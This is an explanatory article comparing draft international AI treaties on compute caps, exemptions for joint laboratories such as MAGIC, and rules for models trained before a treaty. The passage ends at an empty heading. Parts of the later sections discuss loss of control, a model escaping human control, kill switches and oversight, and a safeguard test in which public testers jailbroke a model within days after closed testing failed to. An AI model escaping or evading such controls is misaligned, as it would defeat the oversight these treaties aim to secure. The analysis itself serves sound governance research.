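# Exemptions for joint AI projects and rules for existing models in draft AI treaties

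## What do draft AI treaties limit, and what do they let through?

Draft AI treaties are proposed texts for an international agreement that would restrict how powerful an artificial intelligence system anyone may build. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023, with numbered articles and definitions like those in the arms control agreements they borrow from. No government wrote any of the drafts compared here. Most of them rely on a compute cap, a limit on how much calculation may be used to train a model. A cap needs rules on who, if anyone, may exceed it, such as a laboratory that several states run together, and on models that companies trained above the limit before the treaty took effect.

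### Why the drafts count computation

An AI model at issue here is a large collection of numbers, called model weights, that are found through training. In training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pre-training, the first stage, uses very large datasets to give the model general patterns of language, images or code. Post-training is any further training after that, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Inference is running the model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further.

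Drafters measure training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations, performed over the whole run. The H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, so one chip would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a figure that recurs in the drafts. Developers reach that total by running thousands of chips at once.

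The drafters worry about what a model can do, and they use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system. But a ban has to apply before the training run starts, when nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. The developer does know roughly how large the run will be, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. There is also a practical reason to limit computation. AI chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can find them, count them and deny them to a buyer, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports from the wider literature.

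Compute is still a rough proxy for ability, because the link between them is an observed pattern that changes over time. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, and a fixed cap would gradually lose its effect. Researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should count only pre-training compute or include post-training and inference. The obvious alternatives have problems too. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected abilities beyond those of GPT-4 in its proposed threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues note that the group concedes such abilities are hard to predict, which is why the other drafters chose compute.

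### Where the drafts come from

The earliest of the five is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would set up an international commission and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also research how to make advanced AI safe, could train models using between 10^23 FLOP and that limit, a 250-fold range.

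*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on TAISC, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues credit the text to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The treaty aims to stop a race towards human-level and superhuman AI until there is good reason to think that people can control such systems. States would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, with measures such as outside audits and information security rules. The treaty would enter into force, and so bind its parties, 60 days after the second ratification. In a separate paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed a multinational consortium that could train above 10^24 FLOP, but the treaty text does not allow any such body to exceed the cap.

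Scholefield and colleagues propose the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025 alongside their review of earlier proposals. Two of the three write for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They leave the compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The threshold triggers oversight rather than capping compute, so a developer could train above it, subject to audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure a pause. The treaty expressly gives no exemption to an international research institute. Its drafters don't argue for this choice, but they hardly need to, since a joint laboratory could train above the threshold on the same terms as anyone else.

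The book draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and call their numbers guesses. Their treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

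The MIRI draft, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in November 2025. It copies much of the book draft, often word for word, and keeps the same numerical limits. The main change is that Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of the governing council, at least at first, and let each veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. They want to delay superintelligence until the safety problem is solved, which could take decades.

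### Exemptions and grandfathering

An exemption permits new training above the cap, by a named body or for an approved project, while grandfathering allows the continued use of models trained before the cap took effect. The MIRI draft contains both. Its technical body may authorise exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and exempt projects may train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. People may also keep running models trained before the treaty enters into force, although many of these took more computation to train than the treaty would allow.

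An exemption can add a model more capable than any that exists, so the exemption's safety depends on who holds it and who supervises them. Grandfathering adds no new models, but it leaves old ones in place, which users may learn to use better and developers may try to improve through post-training.

Lifting the cap, unlike granting an exemption, changes the limit for everybody. Miotti provides for a future international agency that could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their restrictions, but they reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt.

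| Draft | Compute cap | Exemption | Existing models | Releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | 10^23 FLOP; absolute ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Joint laboratory, between the two limits | Not covered in the review by Scholefield and colleagues | Not covered in the same review |
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | None; a future agency may lift the cap | Ban on possession and use above the cap, with no exception for older models | Ban on "transfer" above the cap |
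| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (March 2025) | No fixed number; safety institutes set a threshold for audits | None, expressly | Silent | Silent |
| Book draft (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Carve-outs by two-thirds vote of the council | No ban on running them; all further training counts as post-training | Silent |
| MIRI draft (November 2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Carve-outs by the technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | No ban on running them; all further training counts as post-training | No rule in the training article; the commentary accepts that use of released weights will continue |

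Miotti's draft treats existing models most harshly. Its central clause covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap and makes no exception for older systems. On a plain reading, once its government was bound, a company with a model trained at 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have to stop running it and could not keep the weights. "Transfer" would presumably also cover releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The clause would be hard to enforce, because copies of a published model may be on private machines anywhere.

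Identical figures in the table can also measure different things. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the raw total of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Developers can often train at lower precision to save time, so negotiators would have to agree on a counting rule to give a figure such as 10^24 an exact meaning.

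### The MIRI thresholds and the models that already exist

Scher and colleagues set three limits:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs monitoring and advance approval.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal unless a carve-out applies.

To meet the monitoring requirements for a run above the lowest limit, a government would first have to report the training code, the data and the expected total of FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The book draft is less strict. It requires the same kind of report, but a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time.

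The thresholds work together with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* puts a single H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit is based on how quickly 16 chips could reach the thresholds. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's 16-bit speed, and at half their rated output, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited scale of 10^24 FLOP.

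Many models had already exceeded the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP by the time it appeared. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. These three open-weight models are at three to five times the cap. Scher and colleagues also count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. These figures date from 2025, and the public data do not support a confident estimate for many models, so they are best read as a minimum.

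The drafters deliberately set the cap below the state of the art. They expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation more productive by the time a treaty took effect, and they wanted a margin. Grandfathering is therefore important in this scheme, because when such a treaty entered into force, the most capable models would probably be ones that it forbids anyone to train again.

### How far governments have gone

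Governments have used compute thresholds to decide which developers must meet extra duties. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A Biden administration executive order imposed reporting requirements above 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have used the same figure. In each case, developers that met their obligations could train above the threshold. The MIRI draft would instead ban all training above its cap, which is a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the American one.

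Scholefield and colleagues identify the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap compute. Most of the other international initiatives in their survey, which runs to early 2025, rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Some researchers they review doubt that a stricter treaty is feasible soon, because the large powers compete and ratification is slow. These researchers would rather build on standards and non-binding declarations.

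Any agreement on a cap would depend on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a bargain between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a third party caught up. They also judged, as of mid-2025, that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore propose a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and builds up to the full agreement.

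## How would a joint international laboratory be allowed to exceed the cap?

A treaty can ban all training above the cap except at one named joint laboratory. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international authority a similar monopoly over dangerous work on atomic energy. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Other plans give a joint laboratory a narrower permission or make it wait.

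### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that only MAGIC be allowed to train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They set no upper limit on MAGIC's training runs. Below that threshold, they expect work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, to continue as before. They also sketch a second, lower threshold, above which national governments would monitor and audit training more closely.

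To enforce the monopoly, member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because the providers already track the size of the jobs they run. The order would not cover a company or an army that trains in its own data centres, but in the longer term members would also keep a directory of AI chips. They would withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stay out or break the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

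The exemption would apply from the consortium's first day, but MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest of the time, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would rework the design so that people could understand and limit what the model does. Their first target would be a provably safe model that matches existing abilities. If they reached it, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

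This stopping rule is the least developed part of the scheme. Hausenloy and colleagues do not define "provably safe" or say who would judge a proof. They also concede that the case that safer designs are possible is theoretical, with little empirical support so far. A strict reading of the rule might keep MAGIC at the level of 2023 models for decades, while a loose one could let it train models far beyond any that exist.

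The designers want MAGIC to be among the most secure sites on Earth. Its sensitive computers would be air-gapped, meaning physically disconnected from outside networks. Guards, video surveillance and biometric locks would control entry. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so that few people knew the whole project, and would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and a non-compete clause would keep former staff out of similar projects. The designers suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. Soviet spies did obtain bomb designs from inside it, so it is better evidence that a project can be hidden from the public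 than from a rival state.

Any state could join the consortium. The United States and China might found it with a group of supporters, but they would have to commit early to admitting all other states. Membership would not guarantee access to the most advanced research, because Hausenloy and colleagues see a direct conflict between broad participation and security. They propose that many states comply with the ban while a small, vetted group does the research. Researchers would be chosen for expertise and international representation, after checks on security and conflicts of interest. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule, so it is unclear who could order or stop a training run. This could allow a powerful member to take control of the laboratory.

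States outside the inner group would receive a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to come from narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once MAGIC had checked that a result posed no safety risk, it could give the result to every member at little or no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough. Members would then have to divide the profits fairly, but the proposal includes no formula for doing so.

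They acknowledge that a monopoly may slow down safety research, because many independent groups would probably make faster progress. As a compromise, they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be less secure. They also warn that if MAGIC found a way to get today's abilities from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to their largest models and make them much more capable. Because a discovery made for safety could weaken the cap in this way, they would have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

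### Laboratories with a ceiling or a delay

TAISC differs from MAGIC most clearly in limiting the laboratory itself. According to the figures Scholefield and colleagues report, TAISC's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have a monopoly between a tenth of MAGIC's threshold and 25 times that threshold. Its researchers could not exceed the upper limit, however confident they became, unless somebody first raised it.

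The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, reaches a similar result by sorting AI according to risk. Only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop extreme-risk AI. The convention also proposes more institutions than MAGIC does. A council would take the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. The laboratory would do its research under rules set by other bodies. A core group of states could adopt the system first, although the goal is for it to apply everywhere eventually.

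*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would first have countries adopt laws and build institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase would add international institutions to keep these controls stable. The plan also includes a joint project called GUARD. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader took the core idea to be a Manhattan Project for AI combined with a ban on competitors, which is close to MAGIC's monopoly. The same reader suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. That would give the laboratory a commercial reason to release models early, and MAGIC's monopoly is partly meant to avoid such pressure.

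### Why Miotti's treaty has no exempt laboratory

Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, gave the consortium a larger role in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper that Scholefield and colleagues also credit to Akash Wasil. MAGIC would enforce the cap and be the only body allowed to develop AI above it. It would set and revise the threshold, starting at 10^24 FLOP, and certify the national regulators that oversee runs in a band below it. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use, which governments would rehearse in regular drills.

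Miotti's treaty contains no exception for a joint laboratory. Article II obliges each state to prohibit both civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP. Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would verify compliance, study very powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The ban could therefore bind states before the agency existed. Even after it was created, the agency would have to put its computers in some country, and on a plain reading that country would have to forbid any run above the cap.

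Article VI requires compelling evidence of safety before the cap is lifted. MAGIC could gather such evidence by training a series of larger models. Without an exemption, the treaty's agency would have to rely on theory and on models below 10^24 FLOP. It could raise the threshold a little to allow bigger experiments, but then every developer in the world could train up to the new limit, subject to national regulation.

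Article II separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computation they use, so lifting the threshold would not by itself legalise human-level AI. Article VI does not provide for ending that ban, so the parties would presumably have to amend the treaty. This would give them a second chance to refuse. It is unclear whether MAGIC's members would have one.

Miotti does not explain why the treaty leaves out the consortium. The most likely reason is that the treaty is meant to come first. Its introduction calls the MAGIC proposal "concrete and promising", and in *Taking control* Miotti presents the treaty as a way to prepare for an international organisation. States could sign a plain prohibition fairly quickly and negotiate the laboratory's exemption later. The ban would already be in force by then, so a state that disliked the terms of the exemption could leave the ban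 as it was.

### When the exemption would start

Hausenloy and colleagues pair the exemption with the moratorium. Miotti's *Taking control* would let MAGIC build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. This sets a stricter condition for starting than the first proposal does, though the laboratory's own staff would still help judge whether it could go ahead.

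Scher and colleagues put a globally monitored joint project "that proceeds with due caution" near the end of the process, among the possible conditions for lifting the MIRI draft's restrictions. Other conditions are an established consensus that we have working methods for making superintelligence pursue the goals people intend, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. To exceed the cap, an internationally owned laboratory would still need either a general relaxation of the restrictions or one of the draft's approvals for single projects.

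In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when a compute cap should be relaxed. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some weaker AI powers may stay out, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Finke found little to copy in earlier nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements. None of those reviewed set out criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

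Finke compares possible conditions on four points: how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. As a condition, creating a global AI project rates well on verification because states can see whether the project exists. It rates medium on accuracy and low on sovereignty and precedent. A single project could spend more on safety, since no rival would overtake it, but its existence would not show that anyone had solved the safety problem. The project would still need rules for deciding when to build something more powerful. Finke also notes that requiring a particular state to take part would give that state considerable influence over whether the restrictions stayed in force.

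Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address loss of human control over AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they failed to do so, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states committed to research before they agreed on specific measures. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, however, whereas Finke's compute cap would be in force from the start.

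Under Finke's plan, the parties would raise the cap for everyone, probably in steps, rather than reserve development for a joint laboratory. MAGIC would let one body train early, and perhaps alone for a long time, while Finke's plan would make everyone wait. Finke's plan would not require any state to trust a powerful new laboratory, but each increase would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, so the evidence of safety would have to be good enough to cover both.

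The deadline is also a weakness. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a state that wants to resume development could reject the proposed conditions and then refuse an extension. Finke recognises a related problem with fixed terms in general, which is that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing for a surge. Finke also allows a state to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken to date, and it would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. Roughly seven out of ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have a longer notice period. A major AI power could use the same clause to leave the cap within months.

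### The safety dilemma

The cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which raises an objection to any exemption that starts before that problem is solved. If training above the cap is safe, states will want to do it themselves, for defence or for industry, and will see little reason to leave it to a consortium. If it may not be safe, the consortium should not do it either, because a model that escapes human control is no less dangerous when an international body built it.

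The first half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that training is safe in one careful laboratory but unsafe if everyone is allowed to do it. Several national projects might start with good precautions, then drop them to keep up with one another. Hausenloy and colleagues expect competition to favour unsafe systems, since a model is more commercially attractive when it is connected to the internet and has more computing power. They also propose giving states the benefits of the research so that they don't need national projects. This works only if states trust the consortium to share. A government that expects a military advantage from advanced AI may not accept a share of the medical discoveries instead.

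The MIRI draft deliberately sets its cap with a margin below the state of the art, so exceeding the cap is not necessarily dangerous, although the dilemma also assumes that it is. Companies have already trained many models above the cap, the largest of them far above it. A supervised laboratory would probably add little danger by using known methods to train one more model no larger than those. If every developer could do the same, the margin would disappear. A supervised laboratory could therefore reasonably be allowed to train models within a band above the cap while other developers are not.

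A ceiling like TAISC's could keep the laboratory within such a band, but somebody would have to lower it regularly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes about 2.3 × 10^26 today. MAGIC has no ceiling. Once its researchers had matched existing models, the only remaining requirement for going beyond them would be the undefined proof of safety, and the second half of the dilemma would apply in full.

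### Does the danger depend on who trains, and how?

The second half's premise, that the danger is the same whoever trains the model and whatever precautions they take, is wrong for misuse and theft. Criminals cannot easily misuse a model that never leaves an isolated building, and a laboratory with military-grade security is harder to steal from than an ordinary company. How the project is organized also matters. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a central project's board set firm limits on the authority it gives to AI systems, and that human oversight become stricter as those systems speed up the research. A company in a close race would find such limits hard to keep.

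Loss of control is the harder case. Small steps, an air gap and a stopping rule would all reduce the risk if dangerous abilities appear gradually and researchers can detect them before the model can act on them. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. They want control before training because a system might improve rapidly during a run, and they note that some abilities of earlier models came to light only after millions of people had used them. MAGIC would not have millions of users while its models stayed in isolation, so the secrecy that protects the weights would also remove one of the ways developers have discovered what their models can do.

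Finke describes a test that gives some idea of what closed testing can miss. Developers paid people to look for a way around a model's safeguards against harmful requests. In about 3,000 combined hours, no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. The test concerned misuse by people, not a model acting against its makers, so it is only indirect evidence about loss of control. Still, it suggests that a small, vetted staff could be wrongly confident in a system.

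Miotti's criticism of AI companies in *Taking control* also applies to MAGIC. Miotti criticizes voluntary company policies that allow larger models as long as tests find no dangerous abilities, because nobody has a complete list of those abilities or reliable tests for them. Miotti would instead require positive evidence of safety, but admits that experts do not yet know how to produce it. An international laboratory would start with the same tests and gaps in knowledge. However, it would have to prove that a model was safe before building it, whereas the companies could continue until somebody found a danger.

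Proponents can reply that a company that stops because it cannot prove safety may lose its market to a competitor that carries on. A consortium whose monopoly is protected by the cap would not face that risk, so its promise to stop is more believable. Proponents can also argue that research on safer designs is necessary. Scientists can learn a good deal from existing models, but they may have to train a new design at a similar scale to find out whether it performs as well. If the cap is below the state of the art, that experiment is illegal for everyone unless the treaty contains an exemption.

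This is a good argument for letting a laboratory train up to the level of existing models, but a much weaker one for letting it go beyond them, since the freedom to wait helps only if the laboratory uses it. MAGIC might not, because its members would be hoping for scientific and economic benefits and its staff would have spent years on the work. A separate body with the power to refuse each increase would make the stopping rule more credible, and the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* comes closer to providing one than MAGIC does. Even so, that body would need evidence that a more capable model would stay under control. Scher and colleagues and Finke would require such evidence before relaxing the cap for anyone, and there is no obvious reason to hold a joint laboratory to a lower standard.

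## How can a treaty approve single training runs above the cap?

A treaty can also exempt an activity instead of an institution. In Article IV of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues let the technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Any developer in a member state could benefit, not just a single joint laboratory. The draft treaty on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contains almost the same clause.

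Besides permitting supervised training above the cap, a carve-out can make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Because the clause covers "activities", a carve-out might apply to one training run or to every run by every maker of self-driving cars. Neither draft sets a maximum size for an exempted run or an end date for the exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, limits how much its exempt facilities may make.

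It is also unclear whether a carve-out can cover post-training. Further training of an existing model is often the cheapest way to build a medical model, but both drafts ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A hospital that wanted to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training could argue that its run is in the range where approval can be the default. An opponent could reply that easier approval doesn't legalise a run that another paragraph bans.

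### Who decides

In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, a carve-out needs both the Director-General's safety judgement and a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. *Article III* gives each of the 15 council members one vote. If two thirds means two thirds of all seats, approving a carve-out takes ten votes, and six members can block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can therefore block a carve-out if at least one of the ten elected members also withholds its vote.

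The rule might instead mean two thirds of the members present. The council can meet with ten members, and seven votes would then be enough. Article III makes the rule less clear, because it requires a two-thirds vote only to appoint or recall the Director-General and a simple majority for "all other decisions". Lawyers would normally follow the more specific rule, the two-thirds vote in Article IV.

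Raising the cap for everyone would be easier than exempting a single training run. The Director-General can propose a new threshold, which the council can accept by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Supporters of a medical model who had eight of the 15 votes could not exempt it, but if the Director-General proposed a high enough cap, they could make the model legal for any developer to train.

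The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues replaces the vote with a veto. The technical body's authorisation stands unless the United States, China or any state that later joins the council objects. The council may invite other governments to its debates, but they cannot vote. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a developer could not be sure that its exemption was final even after training had begun.

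The two rules differ most when the United States and China disagree with the other members. Under the book draft, ten elected members could approve a run that both governments thought dangerous. Neither government seems likely to accept that, and such a treaty could not work without them. The veto avoids this problem, but it would let either government refuse a foreign company's medical model for commercial reasons, or trade its consent for approval of its own model. Neither could force an approval on the other, since they must also agree on who becomes Director-General.

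### A medical model under the MIRI draft

Suppose Japan has joined the agreement and a Japanese company wants to train a model that reads scans and patient records and suggests diagnoses. The training run would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. At the working speed Scher and colleagues assume, it would take about six years on 16 H100s and about 35 days on 1,000. The company would therefore have to use a large cluster, which the agreement would already require to be in a declared and monitored facility.

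The Japanese government, not the company, would report the planned run to the technical body. The draft has no separate procedure for requesting a carve-out, so this report would presumably also serve as the application. Reviewers would need supervised access to all the training data, including the patient records, and could turn down the run if they got too little access. To protect patients, the technical body would have to log access and prevent copying. The company would also agree in advance on small changes it could make during training without asking again.

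The Director-General would then decide whether the project was safe. It is unclear whether the clause requires this judgement for medical technology, which it lists by name, or only for "other activities". A cautious reading would require it for every exemption, but the draft gives no test for deciding whether a project is safe. The Director-General would have to predict the model's abilities before training, and the drafters chose to count computation because such predictions are difficult. Tests of smaller models built from the same data would help but could not settle the question.

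Even if neither the United States nor China vetoed the run, it might still need written approval from both countries' inspectors, who can also demand changes. The rule requiring this approval covers every run above 10^22 FLOP and makes no exception for carve-outs, which suggests that it applies to exempted runs too. But the carve-out clause mentions only the technical body's oversight, so the company could argue that this replaces the inspectors' approval. It seems better to read the treaty as requiring the approval, since otherwise the largest runs would escape a check that smaller ones face. Requiring approval would also give each government a second chance to block the run.

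The list of permitted techniques also applies to all runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the carve-out clause gives no power to waive it. If the company had invented a better way of learning from scans, the technical body would have to add the method to the list before the company could use it in such a run, and every other developer could then use it too. The method might also fall under the treaty's separate restrictions on research. The MIRI draft doesn't restrict medical research unless it advances "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. *Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they raise ability or efficiency, which could cover a useful medical technique that also works on chatbots.

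During training, the technical body could monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. If it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause until it considered the run safe to continue. These powers seem to apply to exempted runs, because the draft attaches them to the reporting rule for all training above 10^22 FLOP. But the draft doesn't define "worrisome", and during a pause the company would still hold the latest checkpoint, with the abilities the model had already gained.

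The Japanese company might also worry about its secrets. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another article denies governments access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A checkpoint contains the model weights, so the two rules conflict, and the draft does not specify which one prevails.

The most serious gap is in testing after training. The technical body may require tests of models that developers created "within the limits of Article IV". An exempted model exceeds the main limit in Article IV but has permission under the same article, so it is unclear whether the testing power covers it. Article XIII of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty has the same wording. If the power does not cover exempted models, the technical body could require tests of every reported model except the largest. Even where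 the power applies, its stated purpose is to help officials decide whether to change the treaty's thresholds, and a model does not have to pass a test before it can be used.

Under the book draft, an exempted run gets even less supervision. The draft's reporting rule covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so read literally, it excludes our medical model, which is larger. The monitoring rules that depend on the report might not apply either, leaving the company subject only to "oversight", which the draft does not define. Scher and colleagues close this gap by extending the reporting rule to every run above 10^22 FLOP.

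### What authorisation changes

If AI development exceeds the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation, Article II of both drafts requires other states to assume that its aim is to create superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose. The drafts define superintelligence as a system capable of destroying humanity, so training an X-ray-reading model above the limits without authorisation would count as an attempt to build such a system.

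The presumption means that other governments do not have to prove what a developer intends. Intentions are easy to hide, and the drafters also fear that someone could create superintelligence by accident. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. With the presumption, a state that could show that an unauthorised run exceeded the cap would not also have to prove that the developer was aiming for superintelligence.

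Any use of force must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies states should first try measures such as sanctions. A government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Japanese government could use that time to describe the medical purpose of the run, but the draft has no rule that a good explanation rebuts the presumption. The government would probably do better to halt the run, as the treaty requires anyway, and ask the technical body for permission to resume.

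Authorisation exempts the project from this presumption, so another state could no longer treat the size of the run as proof of a forbidden aim. It doesn't show that the model is safe. The project might lose this protection if the company used more computation than it had declared, changed the data substantially or carried on after a veto. It is unclear how far the run could depart from the declared plan before this happened. If the run ended at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP because the company had underestimated the computation needed, a hostile government could argue that nobody had authorised the excess, so a written carve-out would need to state a margin for error.

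Under both drafts, only member states may carry out AI work that needs international supervision, so a hospital in a non-member state could not get an exemption for the same medical model. This exclusion is partly deliberate, since Scher and colleagues intend access to AI chips and supervised uses to be an incentive for states to join.

### Approval as the normal route

Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes audits the normal route to training above the threshold, so the company would not need an exemption. If the safety institutes set the threshold below 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the medical model would go through the same process as a chatbot of that size. The company would not have to prove a medical purpose, and nobody would presume it was trying to build superintelligence.

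Public evaluators would test the model at intervals during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. As an example of such a level, Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Research on how to produce comparable evidence for AI is at an early stage.

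It is unclear who bears the burden of proof. The institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer has to persuade them. But states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development can continue while the evidence is inconclusive. Since tests of AI models are often inconclusive, many cases could depend on which reading applies.

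Much would also depend on who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that security rules may limit an institute's deepest tests to models from its own country, in which case other countries would have to accept its results. A Japanese institute would then be the main judge of the Japanese model. It might understand the project better than a foreign inspector, but could also come under pressure to help a national company. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors might instead have reasons to obstruct a competitor.

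### Does "medical" describe a use or an ability?

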